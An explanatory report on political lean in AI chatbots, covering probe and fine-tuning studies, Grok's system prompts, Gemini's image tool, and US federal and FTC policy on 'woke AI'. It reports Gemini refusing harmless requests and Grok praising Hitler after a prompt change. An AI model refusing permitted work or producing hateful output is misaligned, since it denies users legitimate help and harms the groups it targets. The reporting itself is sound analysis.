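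*The Neutral Mask* (Tam, 2026) compares the internal activations of Llama 3.1 8B before and after fine-tuning. Tam trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads these activations, on 190,491 tweets by members of Congress. The probe found a direction in the activations that separates Republican from Democratic text. She then gave both versions of the model 84 unfinished sentences and measured where each fell along that direction. The base model's scores ranged from −0.50 to 1.25, and the fine-tuned model's from −0.01 to 0.39.

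Fine-tuning also changed the text the model wrote. The base model continued "Medicare for All would" with "be a disaster for the American people", and a sentence on abortion access with "a right, not a privilege". It wrote as whichever partisan seemed likely to have started the sentence. This is another reason base models average out near the centre, since they write in many voices rather than one settled voice. The fine-tuned model described Medicare for All neutrally and gave arguments on both sides of the abortion debate.

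Tam argues that fine-tuning disconnects partisan knowledge from the output without erasing it. When she strengthened features linked to partisan rhetoric, the base model's text turned partisan, but the fine-tuned model's stayed balanced. Yet in her earlier work, steering the fine-tuned model along the whole partisan direction produced partisan text. That result would fit the large swings that Törnberg and Schimmel found when users mentioned their party.

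The evidence comes from one small model released in 2024, and the probe learned its direction from the fine-tuned version only. Tam acknowledges that the base model's scores along that direction cannot be read as Republican or Democratic, so part of the apparent compression could come from applying a direction learned on one model to another. She also suggests that the left lean in earlier studies may come from forced-choice questions. That goes too far, since survey respondents of both parties also saw a left slant in open-ended answers.

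### How fine-tuning could add a lean

Shifting a model's politics takes very little data. Rozado fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on about 34,000 passages from left-leaning magazines such as *The Atlantic*, books by writers such as Joseph Stiglitz, and answers that GPT-3.5 generated for the purpose. He did the same with about 32,000 passages from *National Review*, Thomas Sowell and others on the right. The resulting models, LeftWingGPT and RightWingGPT, scored on the left and right of the political tests, as intended. Each training set held seven or eight million tokens (words or pieces of words), whereas pretraining sets contain trillions.

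Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026), in *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on only 200 economics questions with dry, factually defensible answers that favoured free markets. The model then moved right on criminal justice, the environment and even holiday planning, while left-leaning answers to the same questions moved it left. Answers about music in the voice of a working-class conservative who loves country music had a similar effect. When the researchers put five of the training examples in the prompt instead of fine-tuning, the model shifted in the same direction but less far. This suggests that the links between economics, music and politics already existed after pretraining, and that fine-tuning strengthened them.

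A company could shift a model's politics without putting political content in its fine-tuning data. Examples written in a courteous, inclusive customer-service tone might be enough, if that tone tends to appear alongside progressive views in the pretraining text. This is a guess about commercial models, but it fits Rozado's suggestion that cultural norms among the people who write and rate examples carry over to political topics. He also considers whether other companies trained their models on ChatGPT's answers and so inherited its lean, but he doubts that this could explain the results for every model he tested.

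Reward models are another source of the lean. In *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024) had three public reward models, trained on ordinary human preferences, score 13,855 pairs of left- and right-leaning statements on the same topics. All three preferred the left-leaning statements on average. The researchers then trained their own reward models only to tell true statements from false ones, using three model sizes and four factual datasets from which they removed the little political content they found. Eleven of the 12 combinations of model size and dataset still favoured the left, and the preference was usually stronger in the larger models.

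The team could not find the cause. A simple model that saw only short word sequences showed no matching lean on three of the four datasets, which is evidence against quirks of style as the cause. The team could not rule out the test itself as a source of the lean, because GPT-3.5 wrote both statements in every pair, and a left-leaning model may write better arguments for the left. The truth-trained models favoured the left most strongly on labour unions, and they favoured the right on taxation and the death penalty. If they were simply rewarding truth, one would expect the largest gaps on questions of scientific fact.

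### Whether alignment must lean left

In *On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models* (2025), Thilo Hagendorff of the University of Stuttgart argues that any aligned model, meaning one trained to be harmless and honest, has to lean left. He therefore thinks it is misguided to look for a fault behind the lean.

Hagendorff's argument about harmlessness draws on the work of the psychologist Jonathan Haidt, in which liberals mostly care about preventing harm and treating people fairly, while conservatives also value loyalty, authority and sanctity. Companies train models to avoid hate speech, harassment and exclusion, which are matters of harm and fairness, so the models end up with the liberal set of values. He also argues that an honest model follows the best evidence, including on climate change and vaccines, and that people on the far right reject this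 evidence more often. He concludes that calling the lean a bias amounts to arguing against alignment, and that pushing models towards the centre would make them less truthful or more harmful.

This is partly right, because a model that corrects false claims will correct one side more often when that side makes more of them. A test that counts those corrections as bias is a poor test.

The claim that the lean is inevitable is much weaker. Hagendorff himself says that loyalty, authority and sanctity "are simply not considered in the current AI alignment discourse". That describes a choice by companies, which could choose differently. Harm is also a less partisan idea than he suggests. Opponents of abortion believe that it kills a child, and supporters of strict sentencing want to protect future victims. Training a model to be harmless can push it left only if the training already favors one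 side's view of what counts as harm.

Much also depends on how "left" and "right" are defined. An honest model cannot be on the right if that means denying climate change, but it could be on either side if the right is defined by lower taxes, less immigration or school vouchers, because people who agree on the facts still disagree about what to do. Evidence does not always favour the left. Most economists, for example, reject rent control. Hagendorff supports his case with studies linking left-wing governments to lower inequality and better public health. Even if those links are causal, they concern how governments perform, and a chatbot can avoid harming its users without recommending a party.

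The test results do not suggest that models must lean left. In the study by Faulborn and colleagues, GPT-4 scored close to the centre, while GPT-3.5, from the same company, leaned clearly left. Gemini mostly gave both sides in the Washington Post's test. Hagendorff replies that real neutrality would mean moral relativism or indifference to harm, but a model can be firm about facts and still give both sides of a dispute over values.

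### Deliberate steering

In December 2022, weeks after ChatGPT's release, Elon Musk complained that training AI to be "woke" was dangerous. He founded xAI the following year. Its chatbot, Grok, still gave left-leaning answers at first, which Musk blamed on the internet text it had learned from. In a 2025 report, Rozado ranked a version of Grok as the second least biased of 20 assistants, though it still leaned moderately left.

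xAI has also used Grok's system prompt, which it can change within hours and without retraining. In July 2025 it told Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. Within days Grok was praising Hitler and calling itself "MechaHitler" on Musk's social network X, and xAI removed the line. The experiments by Graham and colleagues suggest how a mild instruction could go so wrong. Their right-leaning economics model gave extreme answers to 28% of open questions about social groups, compared with none from the original GPT-4.1, although nothing in its training data was extreme. A model nudged towards one trait may take on the rest of the character that usually goes with it.

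A later Grok prompt, quoted in *PoliticsBench* (Khetan and Khetan, 2026), is more cautious. Under it, Grok may ignore the required format and "pursue a truth-seeking, non-partisan viewpoint" if a user tries to force a partisan answer to a subjective political question. In the app, such an instruction could also affect Grok's answers to forced-choice tests.

PoliticsBench tests models on 20 role-played dilemmas, such as whether to support a higher minimum wage, and increases the pressure to take a position at each stage. Three other language models, including a version of Grok, score the responses from −100 (conservative) to +100 (liberal). Seven of the eight models tested averaged between 25 and 39. Grok 4.1 averaged −8, but its scores varied so much between scenarios that this average is not significantly different from zero. Elsewhere the paper gives Grok's average as −18 and −23, so the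 exact figure is unreliable.

However, the judges gave a deliberately balanced response a score of about +16, so that is a better neutral point than zero. Measured from there, Grok is further right and the other models are closer to the centre. Grok opposed a $25 minimum wage and a carbon tax, while GPT supported both. Khetan and Khetan reached the models through an outside service instead of the companies' own apps, so the result probably comes more from Grok's training than from its system prompt.

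xAI does seem to have moved Grok, then, but unevenly. A later version still leaned left in the Post's test, and so, even more strongly, did Gab's Arya. Truth Social, Donald Trump's social network, tried controlling the sources instead. Its AI search tool, which the company Perplexity supplied in August 2025, drew mainly on conservative outlets such as Fox News, but still contradicted Trump's claim that the 2020 election was stolen. A developer can choose what a model reads before it answers and still not get the conclusion it might want.

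China goes furthest in setting political requirements by law. Since August 2023, it has required public generative AI services to uphold "core socialist values" and has banned content that incites the overthrow of the state. *It's the Humans, Not the Data* (Bladon and Bent, 2026) offers some evidence of how Chinese developers shape their models, although it tested attitudes to countries, not to socialism. The study compared base and fine-tuned versions of seven small models, four of them Chinese. It gave each model a description of a clash between two countries, such as one shooting down the other's aircraft, and asked which had acted more justifiably. It also swapped the countries' roles and asked which had acted less justifiably, to separate a real preference from a tendency to pick the first answer.

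The base version of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 was neutral towards China. The fine-tuned version favoured China by odds of about 18 to 1, and most strongly against Japan and the United States. Both versions share the same pretraining, so this is clearer evidence than the left–right studies provide that fine-tuning can create, or at least bring out, a preference. But Qwen was the only one of the four Chinese models that was clearly pro-China after fine-tuning. Baichuan and GLM were close to neutral, and Yi was, if anything, slightly against China. Laws that apply to all four developers cannot alone explain that difference.

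The Chinese rules have not given Chinese models a distinct position on American politics either. DeepSeek V4 Pro was among the most left-leaning models in the Post's test. Its developers had little reason to want it to side with American progressives, so its lean is more likely a by-product of training than a policy.

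## How politicians, investors and AI companies have responded

### The charge of "woke AI"

Conservatives had complained about ChatGPT's politics since its release, but "woke AI" became a national issue in the United States mainly because of a dispute over images from Google's chatbot Gemini. Gemini began generating images of people in February 2024. Users who asked for popes, Vikings, the American Founding Fathers or German soldiers of 1943 received pictures of women and of Black, Asian and Native American people in those roles. Some found that Gemini refused explicit requests for white people. Google suspended the generation of images of people about three weeks after the feature's launch and began restoring it that August.

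Prabhakar Raghavan, a Google senior vice president, described two faults. Google had tuned the tool to show a range of people, since a request for a picture of a person walking a dog doesn't specify a race, but the tuning did not account for requests where a range makes no sense. The model had also become far more cautious than Google intended and refused harmless requests. By this account, the strange pictures came from a deliberate policy that was badly applied, whereas the political lean in text answers could arise without anyone choosing it.

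The investor Marc Andreessen argued in his 2023 essay *Why AI Will Save the World* that once a company has a system for restricting speech, governments and activists will press it to restrict more and more. He accepted some limits on what AI may generate, such as a ban on child pornography. He expected AI to become "the control layer for everything in the world", and therefore thought the fight over restrictions on AI would be more important than the one over social media.

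David Sacks, another investor, became President Trump's adviser on AI in 2025. On a podcast from Andreessen's firm that October, he said the term "woke AI" was too mild and proposed "Orwellian AI", meaning AI that distorts answers and rewrites history to suit those in power. He was especially concerned about a Colorado law against algorithmic discrimination in decisions such as hiring. He thought developers could comply only by building a layer of "DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion) into their models.

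Neither argument depends on which party is in power. If the danger is that officials will decide what AI may say, it exists under a conservative administration too. Critics of Trump's policy have since made much the same argument.

### The July 2025 order

Trump signed the executive order "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government" on 23 July 2025. He announced it at an event co-hosted by Sacks's podcast, All-In (TechRepublic, *Trump Exec Order Mandates No 'Woke' AI in Government*). He said Americans did not want "woke Marxist lunacy" in AI models (Axios, *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars*, 2025).

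The text, the White House's *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, is narrower than the speech. It tells the heads of federal agencies to buy only language models developed in line with two Unbiased AI Principles:

- **Truth-seeking:** a model must answer factual questions truthfully, put historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity first, and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory.
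- **Ideological neutrality:** a model must be a nonpartisan tool that does not manipulate its answers in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI". Developers must not intentionally build partisan or ideological judgements into its outputs, unless the user prompts those judgements or can readily see them.

The order binds agencies directly and companies only through the contracts they sign with the government. A company that sells nothing to the government has no duties under it. The order also says the government should be "hesitant to regulate the functionality of AI models in the private ...".

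The exception in the second principle covers partisan judgements that users request, such as when an official asks for a speech in favour of a flat tax. It also covers judgements that users can see for themselves, such as when a developer publishes its instruction telling a model to favour some viewpoint. The order therefore lets vendors comply with the neutrality principle by disclosing system prompts, specifications or test results, and it discourages agencies from demanding a model's weights, the numbers that training produces.

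The word "intentionally" narrows the rule further. If most of the lean is a by-product of pretraining and fine-tuning, a model could answer like a Democrat on most questions without its developer breaking the rule. The rule applies much more clearly to deliberate design choices, such as Gemini's image tuning or a hidden system prompt written to push a model to the right.

The order's examples are less even-handed. All three concern race or gender, and the order gives no example of a right-wing dogma. It also lists "unconscious bias" and "systemic racism" among the concepts that DEI brings into AI. Sacks said publicly that he had recommended the conservative activist Christopher Rufo to define "woke".

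### From the order to the contracts

The Office of Management and Budget, which oversees how agencies spend money, had 120 days to issue guidance and took about three weeks longer. Its director's memo, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), is usually called M-26-04. It required agencies to put the principles into new contracts at once, update their purchasing policies by 11 March 2026, and amend existing contracts where practicable. The memo exempts national security systems, though it encourages agencies to apply the rules there too. It expires after two years unless the budget office extends it.

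Agencies must ask every vendor for an acceptable use policy, a summary document such as a system card, guidance for users, and a way for users to report answers that violate the principles. They may also ask for system prompts, details of content filters, the results of bias tests, and any changes made to comply with the rules of another government. The Washington Examiner's *OMB directs AI vendors seeking government contracts* reported that the memo directs vendors to measure and disclose political bias. This overstates the requirement, because agencies don't have to ask for test results. Hickok (2026) criticised the memo for letting vendors evaluate themselves and giving existing contracts too little scrutiny.

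The General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates contracts that the whole government uses, went further in its draft clause of March 2026, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems*. The draft named DEI, which the budget office had left out when it restated the principles. It also dropped the exception for judgements that users prompt or can see. Read literally, the draft would have stopped vendors from building tools that write partisan arguments on request. Another provision would have barred AI systems from refusing government requests on the basis of the vendor's own policies.

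GSA extended the comment period after industry requests (law firm Wiley, *GSA Delays Rollout of AI Procurement Terms and Conditions*, 2026). A revised draft in June drew more than 75 comments (Will, *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*, 2026). Palantir, which sells software that runs other companies' models, asked GSA to withdraw the rule, arguing that it could not answer for models it did not control. A coalition of contractors said that companies in Palantir's position generally cannot "guarantee model neutrality". Civil-liberties groups also objected to the Unbiased AI Principles.

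GSA issued the final clause at the end of September, and it became mandatory for new contracts on 19 October 2026. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) describes the changes, and the table compares them with the order and the March draft.

| | July 2025 order | March 2026 draft | Final clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Models must be truthful | "Commercial efforts" to ensure truthfulness | "Reasonable efforts" to prioritise accuracy |
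| Ideological neutrality | Required, with an exception | Required, without the exception | Requirement removed |
| Government tests for "unsolicited ideological content" | Not mentioned | Allowed | Allowed |
| Suspension of a model | Not mentioned | Until the vendor fixes the problem | At any time |
| Vendor's costs if the contract ends for non-compliance | Decommissioning costs | Reasonable decommissioning costs | Capped at 25% of the order affected |

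Jessica Tillipman, a procurement scholar at George Washington University, greeted the changes with "Hallelujah" in Will's follow-up article, *‘Hallelujah’* (2026). She took them as a sign that the neutrality requirement was unworkable, both technically and contractually. But GSA has not abandoned it entirely. Vendors must still hand over documents about the principles on request, and the power to suspend a model has grown, because an official who dislikes a model's answers no longer needs to show that the vendor broke a neutrality rule.

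The order and M-26-04 also remain in force, and the Pentagon has kept closer to their wording. In *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*, Harper (2026) reported on a 20 October memo from John Tenaglia, who directs the Pentagon's contracting policy. Tenaglia called compliance mandatory and supplied templates for choosing which documents to demand, inviting bids and writing the contract, which each part of the department may adapt. A company could therefore face a neutrality requirement in a military contract but not in a GSA one.

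GSA's clause may change again, because it is a temporary departure from the agency's regulations and a formal rulemaking is to follow. The Wiley alert *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026) gave 6 November as the planned date for adding the clause to GSA's main purchasing schedule.

### Pressure on companies outside government contracts

In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer-protection agency, proposed a policy that would apply to the private market. Under the proposal, companies whose chatbots give answers reflecting "ideological objectives" may be breaking the law against deceptive business practices (Rozen and Godoy, 2026, *US FTC says AI bias safeguards may run afoul of consumer law*). The warning also covers companies that "alter or steer" a model's outputs to comply with state laws such as Colorado's (Law360, *FTC Says Distorting AI Outputs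 To Follow State Laws Won't Fly*). Sacks had attacked Colorado's law nine months earlier.

The commission argues that companies sell their chatbots as helpful, so customers expect the most accurate answer available, and any undisclosed steering towards another goal deceives them. Keith Fentonmiller replies in Techdirt's *The FTC’s National Nanny Returns* (2026) that the proposal identifies no false advertisement or deceived customer. He also cites a Supreme Court ruling that gave video games full free-speech protection. All fine-tuning steers a model's answers, so the commission would need a way to tell ideological steering from ordinary training.

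Noble and Tsukayama (2026), in *EFF Joins Call for FTC to Drop Its Disastrous AI Policy Proposal*, object that the government may not make itself "the arbiter of truth". Ludwig (2026), in *Trump’s FTC Is Threatening to Punish Big Tech for “Woke AI”*, reports a fear that the FTC's proposal could push companies to promote white nationalist narratives. That outcome is speculative, but the proposal gives companies a reason to remove safeguards against discrimination. The comment period closed on 31 July, according to Techdirt's *The FTC Would Like To Decide Which AI Answers Are Too Woke* (2026).

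Republicans in Congress and the states have mostly demanded documents. In March 2025 Jim Jordan, who chairs the House Judiciary Committee, asked 16 technology companies for their communications with the Biden administration about restricting AI content. The companies included OpenAI, Google's parent Alphabet and Anthropic, but not Musk's xAI. These records could reveal government pressure, but they could not establish whether the models are politically biased, and a committee cannot fine a company for its chatbot's answers.

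That July Andrew Bailey, then Missouri's attorney general, demanded records from Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Meta because chatbots had reportedly ranked Trump last among recent presidents on antisemitism. Microsoft's chatbot had apparently declined to rank the presidents. Bailey suggested that the rankings might violate consumer-protection law, but a ranking of presidents is an opinion, which makes it a poor basis for a claim of deception. He left for the FBI in September without suing any of the four companies.

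### What the companies say

OpenAI set out its position in a February 2023 post called *How should AI systems be, and who should decide?* It told the people who rate ChatGPT's answers not to favour any political group, and called any biases that emerged anyway "bugs, not features". It also promised to let users customise ChatGPT's behaviour within broad limits.

OpenAI later turned this into instructions in its Model Spec, the public description of how its models should behave. The February 2025 version told models to take an objective point of view by default, to present the strongest arguments for several positions where people disagree, and never to steer users in pursuit of an agenda. In October 2026, OpenAI reorganised the document around five values, including honesty and human agency, and retired much of the detailed guidance on style. It reasoned that more capable models need judgement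 in situations the instructions don't cover. This leaves more decisions to the model, so outside tests of its answers matter more than the text of the policy.

When Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025, it said that all leading models had historically leaned left on debated topics. It blamed the training data available on the internet, without mentioning fine-tuning. Meta reported that Llama 4 refused under 2% of prompts on such topics, down from 7% for Llama 3.3, and showed a strong political lean about as often as Grok. In November 2025, Llama 4 still came last of six models in Anthropic's test of even-handedness.

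In August 2025 Meta took on Robby Starbuck, an activist who campaigns against corporate DEI programmes, as an adviser on political bias to settle a lawsuit. Starbuck had sued because Meta's chatbot falsely stated that he took part in the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. This was a factual error that a chatbot could make about someone of any politics. Meta could have fixed it without hiring a partisan, and appointing an adviser from one side is a questionable way to ensure balance.

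Anthropic has clashed most openly with the administration. In October 2025, after its co-founder Jack Clark published an essay on the dangers of AI, Sacks accused the company of using fear to win regulations that would suit it. He then said Anthropic wanted to introduce "woke AI" indirectly, through laws in Democratic states such as California.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, responded that the company supported much of Trump's AI policy and had backed a California safety law that exempted smaller firms. He answered the charge of political bias by citing Rozado's 2025 report from the Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank, which found Claude less biased than most major rivals. The report is fair evidence against the claim that Claude was unusually slanted, but it doesn't show that Claude was neutral, because it found that assistants in general leaned left. Sacks's accusation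 was also more about legislation than about Claude's answers, so the report addressed only part of it.

The use of "woke" has since broadened. In February 2026 Trump called Anthropic a "radical left, woke company" as he ordered agencies to stop using its products. The dispute was over Anthropic's refusal to allow Claude's use in mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, not over how Claude answers questions about issues such as taxes or abortion.

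### Whether neutrality is possible

Many researchers in AI ethics think that no answer can be free of values. A model asked about abortion has to write "fetus" or "unborn child", and choose which arguments come first and how much space each gets. Jillian Fisher and colleagues made this case in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (2025) but concluded that developers should still try to approximate neutrality. That conclusion is sensible because, even if perfect neutrality is out of reach, an answer that gives both sides' reasons is less slanted than one that gives only the left's, and survey respondents from both parties could tell the difference.

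Civil-rights critics worry more about who decides what counts as ideology. The Biden administration treated bias in AI mainly as a risk of unlawful discrimination, whereas Brookings' *Trump's executive orders politicize AI* describes Trump as taking the inverse view, that the focus on equity is itself the problem. The order's two principles can also conflict. If a user asks whether American employers discriminate by race, a truthful answer would mention experiments in which applicants with typically Black names received fewer replies to identical CVs. An official could call that answer ideological, because the order lists systemic racism among the ideas that DEI puts into models.

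Supporters reply that the government has to choose some product and should not spend public money on one that misleads its staff. The order presents this as an obligation to refuse models that "sacrifice truthfulness and accuracy to ideological agendas". The argument is strong for tools that officials use to serve everyone. If an assistant summarised letters from the public and left out the conservative ones, citizens would have good reason to object, just as they would if a civil servant did it.

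Corynne McSherry, legal director of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, told Will that testing models for bias is hard to criticise. She objected instead to the phrase "unsolicited ideological content", which different people will interpret very differently. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology thought that an administration could still use the final clause to coerce a vendor, but that the shorter text left less room to do so. GSA could meet much of this objection by publishing its tests, but in its March draft it reserved the right to keep both the questions and the methods secret.

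Companies usually build one model for many customers, so a vendor that retrains its model to keep a federal contract may also change the answers that people outside government get. A separate system prompt for government users would avoid this, and M-26-04 allows such customisation.

Each of the proposed alternatives has drawbacks. Balance between the parties is the easiest to test, and the two-paragraph answers in the study by Stray and colleagues show that it can satisfy both sides. But it works badly when one party is wrong about a fact, and it leaves out people whose views match neither party's. A model that declines to take sides endorses no one, but if it declines to answer at all, it doesn't help a voter who wants to understand a ballot measure.

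Disclosure places the fewest demands on developers and gives officials the least power over content, which is probably why both the order and some of its critics favour it. It works for written instructions but does little about an unintended lean, which the developer may not know how to describe, unless the company also publishes test results.

Another option is to offer several models with different, known outlooks, so that users can choose an assistant much as they choose a newspaper. This would suit people who do not trust any single body to judge bias, and no official would have to define neutrality. So far, the available models have varied less than their labels suggest. Gab's Arya, for example, gave left-leaning answers.
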